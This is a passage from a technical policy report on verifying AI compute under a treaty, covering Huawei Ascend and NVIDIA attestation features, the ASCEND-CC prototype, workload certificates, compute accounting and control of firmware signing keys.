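Privacy and Model Confidential Computing (PMCC) is a further layer of protection for inference. It transforms the weights, inputs and outputs so that the NPU can compute with them while an attacker who reads the memory sees only transformed values. Huawei doesn't publish the transformation, but a simplified example shows how such a scheme can work. Take a layer that multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, and choose two secret invertible matrices P and Q. The system stores W′ = Q W P⁻¹ instead of W and receives x′ = P x instead of x. Then

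W′ x′ = Q W P⁻¹ P x = Q (W x)

so whoever knows Q can recover the right answer, and neither W nor x ever appears in memory. The protection depends heavily on the choice of P and Q. If they only reorder rows and columns, every weight is still visible, just in a different place. Real models also apply nonlinear functions between layers, which restricts the choice further. An outsider can't judge PMCC's strength without these details.

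The secret values, which Huawei calls obfuscation factors, are specific to one NPU and stay in its secure area. In client mode, the user's device transforms the requests and restores the answers, so the server never handles readable data. In server mode, the server does both, which makes PMCC easier to add to an existing service but exposes readable data to the server.

Huawei says PMCC reduces performance by less than 1% if it protects only the inference data, and by around 5% if it protects the weights, whether or not it also protects the data. Huawei doesn't state which model, NPU or workload it measured.

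PMCC would complicate the hash comparison used to check the treaty rule that a data center may serve only declared models. If each NPU has its own factors, the same model's transformed weights would have a different hash on every chip. Software would have to hash the weights before the transformation, and the report would have to cover that software too. PMCC also binds weights to a chip, but this would do little to stop a state from running the model elsewhere, because the state would normally still have the original file.

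### What the certifications cover

Huawei states that its BSBC and BaseBIOS boot firmware, the firmware that runs on the HSM, and iBMC have passed Common Criteria certification at "EAL4/5+". Under this international scheme, a licensed laboratory examines a product against a document that defines what it is evaluating. Levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily stronger protection. A plus sign marks extra requirements.

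Huawei doesn't say which level applies to which component. The list also omits the parts that matter most for confidential computing on the NPU, namely the TEE extension component, PMCC and the software that measures applications.

The certificates may not cover Ascend. Huawei makes almost the same claim about the same four components on its Kunpeng page, and BaseBIOS and iBMC sound more like parts of a server than of an accelerator. A verifying state would have to get the certificates and check which product versions they cover before treating them as evidence.

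### What the Kunpeng CPU adds

As with NVIDIA's GPUs, evidence about the software on the server has to come from the CPU. Huawei planned to use Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which shields whole virtual machines, but Arm servers on the market lacked full hardware support for it. So Huawei built virtCCA, which imitates that architecture's main functions using TrustZone, an older Arm feature that divides a processor into a normal and a secure world.

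When a software container starts in such a virtual machine, it collects the hash of its image, its configuration and its security policy. It combines them with attestation data from the CPU, and an outside verifier checks the result before releasing any secrets. Inspectors could use this to identify a training program in a container if they had the hash of an approved one.

According to Huawei's Kunpeng TrustZone glossary, an attestation key signs the CPU's attestation reports, and an identity key signs the attestation key. An attestation service issues the attestation keys, but the glossary doesn't identify who runs it. This is an important gap for inspectors, because the operator may be able to issue a key to an impostor.

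Huawei's Confidential Device Assignment framework can also connect a shielded virtual machine to accelerators that lack confidential computing. A module in the Kunpeng CPU blocks other software from reaching the device, and the accelerator doesn't have to authenticate itself. A genuine report from such a server could therefore contain no evidence about the NPU's firmware.

### A research design that leaves out the CPU

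A year before the white paper, researchers at Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zurich published a different design in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). They built a prototype on an Ascend 910A by modifying the chip's firmware. *GUARDAIN*, also by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, appears to be a later version of the same work and adds tests of training.

In this design, the model's owner, the data's owner and the cloud company distrust each other, and they trust only the NPU. In NVIDIA's H100 mode, users also have to trust the CPU's security features and the operating system and driver inside the confidential virtual machine. Dhar and colleagues avoid relying on these components because each one adds code that may contain flaws, researchers have already undermined CPU-based environments through side channels, and a design that needs a certain CPU works on fewer servers.

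The design assumes that the NPU has an HSM on the chip and a fused key from the manufacturer that nobody can extract. It also assumes that the NPU's control processor checks at start-up that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. The design does not cover side-channel attacks, which an inspected state with its own laboratory could well attempt.

Attestation has two parts. When a user sets up a session, the NPU sends a signed measurement of its firmware, roughly as other accelerators do. The second part, task attestation, is more unusual and covers the work the NPU is given. The server sends the NPU a model as a queue of tasks rather than as one program. Each task points to a small program in memory, called an operator, that performs a step such as multiplying two matrices. Even if the firmware were genuine, a malicious server could add a task that copies out the weights.

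The prototype prevents this with message authentication codes (MACs), which are checksums that only someone with a secret key can compute. The model owner shares a key K_M with the NPU, and the data owner shares another, K_D. For a model with three operators B₁, B₂ and B₃, the procedure is:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and operators and computes a code for each operator, bᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ). It then computes one code for the whole sequence, b = MAC(K_M, b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ b₃), and sends b to the data owner.
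2. The server loads the encrypted model into the NPU, chooses a memory address for each operator, and sends the list of addresses A to the data owner.
3. The data owner approves both by computing P₁ = MAC(K_D, A) and P₂ = MAC(K_D, b).
4. The server orders the NPU to run the model. The NPU's task scheduler first cuts off the server's access to the memory and the task queue.
5. The scheduler reads the addresses out of the queued tasks and recomputes P₁. If the result differs, it aborts.
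6. A program in the NPU's firmware decrypts the operators, checks their codes and their order against P₂, and only then decrypts the weights.

The NPU checks which operators it is about to run and in what order, so the result is closer to a workload claim than any of the 31 claims in NVIDIA's token. For training, the prototype combines the forward pass, backward pass and weight update into a single graph and checks that graph. In principle, someone who had read the operators could therefore refuse to approve any graph containing a weight update, as a ban on training with inference chips would require.

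As it stands, the design doesn't give an inspector this power. Under a treaty, the inspected state would own both the model and the data, so it would approve its own forbidden run. The verifying state would have to hold K_D, and even then it would see only codes unless the inspected state disclosed the operators. Only parties that share the key can trust a MAC, so inspectors couldn't show one to a third party as evidence, as they could a signature. The NPU also doesn't count how often it runs an approved graph.

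The measured overhead is mostly low. Dhar and colleagues found that inference overhead on a very small language model with 125 million parameters was 16% for inputs of 50 tokens (pieces of text) and 0.9% for 2,000 tokens. On versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion parameters, inference overhead was generally under 0.1%. Training a 162-million-parameter model took 0.16% longer. Loading a model took noticeably longer because the NPU has to decrypt and check everything, but this happens once per session.

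The prototype ran on a single chip, and the design doesn't extend easily to a cluster. When a model is spread over many NPUs, they constantly exchange results, which the sender would have to encrypt and the receiver decrypt. The links between 910A chips carry 480 gigabits (60 gigabytes) per second, but the prototype encrypts at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of that. The researchers conclude that dedicated encryption hardware would be necessary, so this version could not protect or attest a training run on 1,024 accelerators. The design also blocks profiling tools to stop leaks, much as NVIDIA switches off performance counters, and this removes data that an inspector might have wanted.

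It isn't established whether any of this has reached customers. Dhar and colleagues don't mention a product. Like their design, Huawei's NPU TEE draws the boundary around the NPU, and the white paper lists "task-level zero-trust verification" among the features of a combined Ascend and Kunpeng platform. That feature may derive from task attestation, but Huawei doesn't explain the phrase.

### Which chip has which feature

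Huawei doesn't say which Ascend models have the NPU security features it describes, so the only model with documented features is the 910A, which the research papers cover.

| Hardware | Feature | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910A | HSM, fused key, signed firmware, measured boot | Described by Dhar and colleagues as the basis of their design |
| Ascend 910A with modified firmware | Confidential computing, task attestation | Research prototype |
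| Ascend NPUs, models not named | Secure boot, DICE, application measurement, NPU TEE, PMCC | Claimed by Huawei, September 2025 |
| "Next-generation" Ascend platform | Strict limits on what cluster management software can access | Claimed by Huawei, September 2025 |
| Kunpeng CPUs, models not named | Secure boot, DICE, HSM, virtCCA | Claimed by Huawei |

Before a treaty could require attestation from Ascend chips, negotiators would need a list from Huawei showing which security features each chip in the declared cluster has and whether they are switched on.

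### Keys, certificates and reference values

Huawei almost certainly holds the firmware signing keys. In Dhar and colleagues' design, the 910A accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Caliptra allows the chip's owner to add a second signature, but Huawei doesn't mention this option.

It is less clear who certifies the NPU's identity. In *ASCEND-CC*, the vendor signs the chip's keys. *GUARDAIN* assumes that the cloud provider has the certificate system through which users recognize a genuine NPU. On a treaty cluster, the inspected state would be in the cloud provider's place and could certify a fake chip. The white paper names a certificate authority only for QingTian Enclave, a shielded environment on CPUs in Huawei's cloud, and each regional or separate deployment of the cloud has its own authority. Huawei probably issues the NPU's certificates, but the white paper doesn't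 confirm this.

In the white paper, Huawei also gives no source for reference values. Without them, an inspector could check a signature and tell whether all 1,024 NPUs had the same firmware and whether it had changed since the last visit, but not whether it was the official release. Inspectors could take reference measurements from Ascend chips bought elsewhere. A match would show only that the inspected state ran the same firmware as other customers, though that would still make it harder to use a secret custom version.

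The cryptography is only partly documented. Dhar and colleagues used AES-GCM with 128-bit keys for encryption and a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on the keys, both of which are standard worldwide. The white paper doesn't name the hash and signature algorithms in the NPU's own reports. TCMs use China's national algorithms, SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes, whose specifications are public, so foreign experts could write software to check the signatures and hashes. In September 2025, Huawei was still only planning to add post-quantum cryptography to its processors and accelerators.

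### Ascend and NVIDIA compared

| Point | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Huawei Ascend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | Closed firmware, but public driver code and documentation show the sequence | Secure boot claimed, sequence not described in the white paper |
| Contents of a report | 64 measurement records | Chip identity and "security status", format not described in the white paper |
| Checks on running software | None of the jobs | Continuous measurement claimed |
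| Trust in the CPU | Needed for confidential computing | Not needed for the NPU TEE, according to Huawei |
| Certificates | NVIDIA's root, with a revocation service | Issuer not named in the white paper |
| Reference values | Published by NVIDIA | No source given in the white paper |
| Outside evidence | Gu and colleagues' study of a working H100 | Common Criteria laboratories, if the certificates cover Ascend |
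| Stated overhead | 1.0% to 7.5% for inference on Blackwell | Under 1% to around 5% for PMCC |

Huawei and NVIDIA each measured their own overheads, and outsiders must take each company's word that its chips' keys are secret. Outsiders can check more of NVIDIA's other security claims than Huawei's. NVIDIA's customers can request a report and check it with public tools, and other companies document its confidential-computing feature. Alibaba Cloud, for example, gives customers sample code to test whether the feature works on a GPU.

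Huawei makes more ambitious claims for Ascend in one respect, the measurement of running software, and an outside test would be most valuable there. Testers could change a key file or an access rule on a working server and see whether the next report differed. A user found in the same way that NVIDIA's report didn't reflect a modified kernel driver. Testers would need an Ascend server with the feature switched on and a description of the report format, but not Huawei's source code. Rebuilding the Dhar prototype would be harder, because the 910A is supposed to reject firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed. The researchers presumably needed Huawei's help to load their own version.

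## How far is a firmware report from a claim about a training run?

Suppose the inspected state declares that its 1,024 accelerators, all of them H100s, spent 30 days training one model. Take 10¹⁵ operations per second as each chip's peak speed, and assume that the chips reached 40% of it, because they spend much of a training run waiting for data. The run then used

1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations

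or about a tenth of the treaty's limit of 10²⁵. At this utilization the cluster would need about 283 days to reach the limit, compared with 113 days at full speed.

The verifying state can count chips and days, but it can't easily check the 40% utilization figure. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Between 1% and 90% utilization, the same chips could have done from 2.7 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in those 30 days.

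The verifying state could also estimate the computation from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.77 trillion tokens would take about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The state would need to know both figures and have some assurance that the code is ordinary training code, but it would not have to guess utilization.

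| What the verifier needs | What it is for | What signs it on an H100 server today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip model and firmware | Peak speed | The GPU |
| Code | Operations per token, and whether the job was training at all | Not the GPU; the CPU can sign a measurement of the software in a confidential virtual machine at launch |
| Data | Number of tokens | Nothing |
| Weights before and after | Number of parameters, and which model came out | Nothing |
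| Duration | Chip-hours | Nothing |
| Which chips worked together | Size of the run | At most the GPU's connections to NVSwitches |
| All other work in the same month | Whether the state left anything out | Nothing |

Even the first row requires some trust, because the report identifies the chip but not its speed. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could understate a chip's performance. Inspectors could compare the chip with known ones, or take a few samples apart to work out how many operations the chip does per clock cycle.

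### The missing links

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. An accelerator can therefore produce the same measurement whether it spends the next month idle or running forbidden training.

After start-up, software on the CPU determines what the GPU does by sending it a stream of small programs, called kernels, and the data they work on. The GPU's signed measurements cover neither. Dhar and colleagues' Ascend prototype does check the list of operations before running it, but only on a single chip.

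The inspected state can also take a GPU out of confidential-computing mode and then give it work from software that no report covers. A report that inspectors collected while the mode was on is no evidence about what the GPU did afterward.

No part of the server produces a signed count of operations either. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a chip would need meters for clock cycles or similar activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, and a key to sign the readings. The H100 has performance counters, but NVIDIA turns them off in full confidential-computing mode. Counting also needs a clock that the owner can't manipulate, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists accurate timekeeping among its design goals.

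Even perfect meters would count operations per chip, while the treaty's limit applies to each model. The 1,024 readings could come from one large run or a hundred small ones. O'Gara and colleagues find no obvious component that could establish the layout of the whole cluster, because a server's CPU can identify the devices in its own server and a network card or switch can identify only its direct neighbors. They suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip, so that whoever hands out the keys controls which chips can work together. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt NVLink traffic between them, but a run on 1,024 chips also sends traffic over the network between servers.

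The hardest gap to close is omission, because a missing record doesn't cause any signature check to fail. A state could hand over perfect records for 900 chips and none for the other 124, or delete the records of one run and keep those of another. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting.

### Measuring the software on the CPU

The CPU is the easiest place to start, because it can already measure a confidential virtual machine. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that measured boot can continue past the firmware to measure the operating system and then the application. If the virtual machine contains a small program that hashes every training script before starting it, the CPU's report covers that program, and the program's log covers the scripts.

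Both states would have to agree on the correct hash for the virtual machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes a platform of Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs on which each virtual machine is deterministic and has its own fingerprint. "Deterministic" presumably means that the same source files always produce the same image. If so, experts from both states could build the image separately and compare the results, without asking a chip maker for reference values. They couldn't do this for NVIDIA's GPU firmware, which is closed.

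*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates workload attestation with trusted execution environments as needing more research and development before governments could use it on accelerators, mainly because it describes GPU confidential computing as limited to one GPU. That limit is out of date, because Hopper and Blackwell both support eight GPUs per virtual machine. But attesting 128 virtual machines separately is still far from attesting a single training run across them.

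### Signing the code, the data and the result

Someone has to record a training run while it happens. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* explains that an auditor who later receives the weights and the inputs can't be sure the inputs produced those weights, because developers generally can't reproduce weights exactly.

Mithril Security, a French security company, built an open-source tool called AICert that makes such a record with a TPM, whose registers work like the register R in measured boot. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the procedure:

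1. AICert sets up a virtual machine at a cloud company. As the machine starts, it records its firmware and operating system in registers 0 to 13.
2. The AICert server puts a hash of its own certificate in register 15 and hashes of the training inputs in register 14.
3. It builds a software container with those inputs and fine-tunes the model, which means that it trains an existing model further.
4. It hashes the output and extends register 8 with the result.
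5. It asks the cloud company for a quote, which is a signed list of all the register values, and turns this into a certificate.
6. The user checks that the quote comes from a genuine TPM and that the approved software was running, and then compares the hashes of inputs and outputs.

The certificate links a particular set of weights to particular code and data, which no NVIDIA report does. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* lists compute usage among the hashed items, so the record could also include the number of operations or chip-hours. Software on the server presumably has to supply that figure, which would then be only as reliable as the software.

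Mithril Security built AICert so that users could check an AI developer without trusting it. The company explicitly trusts the cloud provider, which also supplies the virtual TPM, but under a treaty the inspected state would own the cluster and could run a false TPM. None of AICert's published steps includes a report from the GPU. AICert also certifies only that certain code ran on certain data, so an inspector would still have to read the code to know whether it was training and the data to know what it contained.

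EQTY Lab's commercial product, Verifiable Compute, starts from the trusted execution environment instead. According to Hedera, a distributed-ledger network and partner of the company, the product uses the protected environment of Intel's fifth-generation Xeon CPUs and extends it to NVIDIA GPUs through confidential virtual machines. In a talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the company claims that the records show the data, the code, the place of execution and the person responsible. AIwire (2024) reported the launch with the promise of a tamperproof record of "every data object and code computed". The record can only cover work done inside the protected environment. If the inspected state trains a model on the same GPUs without EQTY Lab's software, there is no record of that training.

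EQTY Lab (2025) announced in July that the product ran on Blackwell and was over 400,000 times faster than "conventional methods". The comparison doesn't show how much the recording would slow a training run, which an inspected state would want to know. Outsiders would need to test the company's claims before a treaty could rely on them.

Researchers have built similar systems. *Atlas* (2025) covers the whole life of a model, from data to deployment, and its reference implementation uses trusted execution environments. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is an open-source training platform that issues a signed bill of materials for every job. It hashes the datasets, settings, container image and finished model, and collects resource metrics that would help with counting chip-hours. The platform makes the record itself, so the record doesn't rely on reports from the developer's code. It works as a neutral observer,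 which two rival states would have trouble agreeing on. The inspected state won't train its best models on its rival's platform, and the rival won't accept records from a platform the inspected state runs.

### A computation that two parties approved

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, piloted a different arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the AI developer Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. The institute had test questions it would not normally show to a developer, and Anthropic had a model it would not normally hand over. The test ran on an H100 in confidential-computing mode in Microsoft's cloud, and an AMD CPU provided the other half of the protected environment.

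Each side put its confidential material on its own server, along with an invented substitute that the other side could look at. A researcher wrote the test program using the substitutes. Both sides then read and signed the program and could check the reports from the CPU and the GPU. The real material was encrypted and sent to the protected environment only after these steps. The environment ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

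With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of transfer and computation. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% for the GPU's own slowdown but did not measure it. They conclude that the time people need to agree on a computation is a bigger obstacle than hardware speed.

The 2024 pilot tested GPT-2, a public model, on five rows from a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot did not protect anyone's real secrets, but that a later test did. In the later test, the auditing organization AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts in protected GPU environments. Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators did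 not see the weights.

In a treaty, this joint approval would put the verifying state in the hospital's position. In an ordinary attestation, the inspected state chooses the program and the report attests to it. If both states must sign the program first, a passing report is evidence that a program known to both of them ran. The verifying state could use this to test a declared model for dangerous abilities without receiving the weights. However, it would also need a hash to tie the tested weights to the weights in use, and the test would not show what the cluster did for the rest of the month. The evaluation also ran in Google's cloud, which would be the wrong host for a treaty test of Google's own model.

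### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues sketch how the accelerators themselves could produce evidence about training. A workload certificate is a signed statement of how a result came about, for instance that a certain program produced certain weights from certain data. They say that a limited version already exists as open-source software. Their fuller version relies on system software that secure boot forces the cluster's chips to run:

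1. When the inspected state loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the system software has access to it.
2. The system software tests the declaration against the code and the data that move through the cluster. During training, chips regularly combine their results in operations called all-reduce, so the declared weights should be involved in these.
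3. It then checks the treaty rule itself, for example by running a safety test on the weights.
4. It signs a certificate with the results. If the checks are too complicated to run on the spot, it signs a log that the verifying state can analyze later in a shielded environment.

The second step is necessary because a file's hash doesn't show what the file is for. A state could train a forbidden model, hide its weights inside harmless-looking output and declare something else as the result. It could also generate training data inside the cluster, so that the data never crosses the boundary where a simple logger would record it. Baker and colleagues list identifying disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem.

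The chips in a run also have to identify each other. Otherwise a state could connect a few accelerators that don't run the certificate software, pass data through them unrecorded, and still collect valid certificates from the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require a certificate from the others before working with them, or that the coordinating CPU keep a list of the participating chips and include it in the certificate.

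For the 30-day run, a useful certificate would contain at least

Sign(K, H(code) ‖ H(data) ‖ H(W_start) ‖ H(W_end) ‖ chip list ‖ start and end time ‖ serial number)

where K is the signing key, W_start and W_end are the weights before and after training, and H is a hash function. The verifying state could have the hashed files examined in a shielded environment, calculate 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations from them, and compare the result with the chip-hours that the list and the times imply.

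### A true record and a complete one

A signed record can accurately describe a computation that was not real training. An inspected state that had secretly trained a model could disguise its origin by putting the finished weights in a dataset and writing a "training" program that copies them out. AICert would correctly certify that this code ran on this data and produced these weights.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two checks. A verifier has to check that declared work is *correct*, meaning that it happened as described and complied with the rules, and that the declarations are *complete*, meaning that no work is missing. The record is incomplete if the state reports the 30-day run accurately but hides a second run on other chips. It is incorrect if the state lists every chip-hour but calls half of them weather forecasting.

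To check correctness, a verifier can re-run parts of the work. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, trains from the first with the declared code and data, and checks that the result is close to the second. Hardware introduces small random differences, so an exact match is unlikely, but Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

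Re-running alone would not catch the program that copies finished weights, because the copying would work the second time too. Baker and colleagues propose to accept only code with the structure of ordinary training:

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), with g_i = ∇L(W_i, X_i)

Here W_i are the weights at step i, X_i is a batch of data, L measures the model's error on it, g_i is the resulting gradient (the direction in which to change the weights), and u is a simple update rule. The verifier runs these parts separately, so the update rule has no access to the data and can't copy weights out of it. The verifier can also require random starting weights and a random data order, which makes it much harder to construct data that lead to a chosen result. Random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training. This kind of training is a growing part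 of what treaty verifiers would want to check. Baker and colleagues also describe these defenses as heuristics that someone may find a way around.

The system software could number its certificates so that the verifying state can check whether it has received all of them. The chip keeps a count in storage that nobody can reset. If the count is 41 and the inspected state hands over 40 certificates, one is missing. The verifying state sends a nonce with its request so that the inspected state can't replay an old count. In a variant, the chip holds the certificates in ordinary memory along with a password that the verifying state supplied at start-up. If the inspected state cuts the power to erase the certificates, it erases the password too. In the strictest version, the chip regularly sends out its certificates and slows down if it gets no receipt.

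All of these counts fail if the state can start the chip without the certificate software, run a job and restart it normally, so they depend on secure boot that the owner can't switch off. A method that doesn't depend on the accelerator's own software would be a valuable cross-check.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares how much computing the cluster could have done with how much the declared work explains. The simplest of the three versions that Baker and colleagues describe counts active chip-hours from outside, for example with electricity meters on the servers, and calculates

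explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

In the example, 1,024 chips ran for 720 hours, or 737,280 chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the declared 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations would take all 737,280 chip-hours.

The verifying state can't simply accept the 40%, because the inspected state has a reason to understate how well its software works. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches around 50%. At 50%, the same operations account for only 589,824 chip-hours and leave 147,456 unexplained, a fifth of the total. The verifying state can't tell an honest state with slow software from one that trains at 50% and uses the spare time for something else. In 30 days, that spare time would allow 2.65 × 10²³ undeclared operations.

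A gap of this size would be tolerable at one site, because it comes to about 1.8 million chip-hours over a year, while a run of 10²⁵ operations at 50% utilization takes about 5.6 million. But four sites with the same gap could together complete such a run within a year. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could help the other side speed up its software, perhaps in return for payment, since faster software would save the other side money. But this would give technology to a rival.

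The second version estimates operations from power consumption. If P(t) is the power a chip draws and e(t) is the number of operations it does per joule, then

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Power is easy to measure, but e(t) depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. Training software also often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them, to save memory. If an honest state repeats a quarter of its operations this way, its chips do 1.25 operations for each one the model needs, and a verifier that allows for no repetition would find 20% of the total unexplained.

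A state could also cheat by exploiting differences between machines. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The state declares that each server did the job it is worse at, for a total of 100 units of each job. In fact each server did the job it is better at, so the state has another 100 units of each that it didn't declare. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting declarations that assign jobs this inefficiently.

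The third version compares patterns in power use and network traffic over time. These patterns differ between training, inference and other work, so the verifier could check whether each chip-hour has the pattern that the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues recommend studying whether someone could fit a job into fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal pattern.

Work unrelated to AI also needs an explanation, since data-center GPUs run physics simulations too. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other chips or re-running samples of it, as with training.

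Checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete support each other. A state can inflate its declared operations to cover chip-hours it spent on something else, so the verifier has to look for duplicate jobs and code full of useless calculations. Conversely, a state whose chip-hours are nearly all accounted for has little computing left to fabricate a convincing training record.

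### What the three rules could get from such records

A true record that covers every session could establish how much computing went into a declared model, and so whether it exceeded the limit of 10²⁵ operations. Ten sessions like the one in the example total 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, although each is far below the limit. The verifier can link sessions by checking that each one's starting weights have the same hash as the previous one's final weights. A state could break this chain by changing a single weight between sessions. The treaty would therefore have to require every run to start from either verifiably random weights or weights with a certificate. No set of true records can rule out an undeclared run, so this rule also needs compute accounting at every site and inspectors to look for hidden sites.

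The ban on training with inference chips depends even more on complete records. A certificate that a chip ran inference for one hour is no evidence about the next hour, so the records would have to cover nearly all of each chip's time. Accounting for that time is easier here because inference software doesn't normally recalculate results, so the power-based estimate doesn't have to allow for repeated operations. But if 20% of the time were unexplained, a good deal of training could still take place. Like the bandwidth limits, the ban would not stop chips from generating training data through inference for a model elsewhere.

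True records alone could help most in verifying the rule that only declared models may serve users. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a certificate for each output that links it to the input, the weights and the configuration of the trusted execution environment. Inspectors from the verifying state could use the service as ordinary customers and check the certificates they receive. A missing certificate or an unknown hash would be evidence of a violation, and the inspected state couldn't tell which customers were inspectors.

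No company sells this yet, according to *Beyond Training*, which rates it as requiring research and development. Anthropic and Google attach signatures to some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but these don't link an answer to the weights that produced it. Certificates for customers would also miss any model that the state uses only internally, for its own research or its armed forces. To find such a model, the verifying state would again have to account for the chips' time.

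## Who can sign and replace the firmware?

A certificate for a training run is only as reliable as the firmware that signs it, and the accelerator's maker can replace that firmware by releasing an update. Suppose experts from the verifying state spend a year examining one version and find no back door. The next day the maker releases a new version, the inspected state installs it, and all 1,024 chips send reports that match the new reference values, even though the experts have not examined the new firmware.

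How much a passing report is worth to a rival state therefore depends on who can approve firmware and who can withdraw the approval.

### Writing, installing and approving firmware

NVIDIA publishes the reference values for its GPUs and can revoke their certificates. It also holds the signing key, which lets its holder decide which firmware the chips can run. A treaty could divide these three powers.

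NVIDIA can write new firmware, but the operator has to install it. The operator can choose among signed versions, and Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker in the operator's position may also rewrite the firmware in the board's flash memory. But the chip will only run firmware signed by NVIDIA.

Measured boot would expose a special firmware version made for one foreign data center. But if NVIDIA hid a back door in a regular release, every customer would install it and its measurements would match the published values.

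NVIDIA could also withdraw the reference file for an older firmware version, which would push owners to update, or revoke the certificates of a batch of chips. An honest inspected state would then fail its next inspection for reasons outside its control.

Chip-wide settings can change without any new firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. A treaty that controlled every firmware signature would still need a way to monitor these settings.

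| Power | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Chip with Caliptra | Huawei Ascend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign firmware | NVIDIA | Maker; the owner can add a signature for Caliptra's own firmware | Almost certainly Huawei |
| Choose which signed version to install | Operator | Operator | Presumably the operator |
| Publish reference values | NVIDIA | Maker; outsiders can calculate the values for Caliptra's open firmware if it compiles identically | No source given |
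| Revoke a chip's certificate | NVIDIA | Maker, for the identity from the factory | Not documented |

A government might gain these powers by pressuring the company. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors to do so. The episode did not involve firmware, but a rival state could reasonably conclude from it that US leaders have influence over the company that holds the keys.

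### Rollback protection and key revocation

An update removes a flaw for good only if rollback protection keeps the old version out. The chip often stores its minimum version number in fuses, which it can burn but never restore. Because fuses run out, makers typically use a separate security number that they raise only for serious flaws. An update then works like this:

1. The chip's minimum is 4, and it runs firmware with security number 4.
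2. Somebody finds a flaw, and the maker signs a repaired version with number 5.
3. The operator installs the repaired version. The chip accepts it because 5 is above the minimum.
4. Software on the chip or the server raises the minimum to 5.
5. From then on, the chip rejects the flawed version, although its signature is still valid.

The operator can still return to the older firmware between steps 3 and 4. Makers have a good reason to allow this, since the new version may not work on every server, but an inspected state could keep its chips at this stage for years. A treaty would therefore have to set the minimum version itself and require reports that show it.

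A mistaken signature is also hard to take back. In 2021 NVIDIA limited the speed at which some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a developer driver that lifted the limit on one model. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it. If a maker mistakenly signed firmware that lifted a treaty limit, the inspected state could keep using it until the minimum security number rose above that version's. Raising the security number can also work against owners. If a government compelled a maker to add a restriction and raise the number, owners who installed the update couldn't return to the unrestricted version.

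A signing key can be revoked on the chip or at the verifier. On a chip with Caliptra, the maker can burn a fuse that disables one of its public keys, and the ROM then rejects all firmware signed with that key, including old genuine releases. With NVIDIA's online check, the verifier learns that a certificate is no longer valid, but the chip keeps running as before. It is unclear whether NVIDIA's GPUs can also disable a firmware key in their fuses.

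### What a stolen key is worth

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It demanded, among other things, that NVIDIA remove the mining limit from its gaming cards. The group then published part of the data, including two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign drivers and other Windows programs. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, security researchers found malware signed with the stolen certificates.

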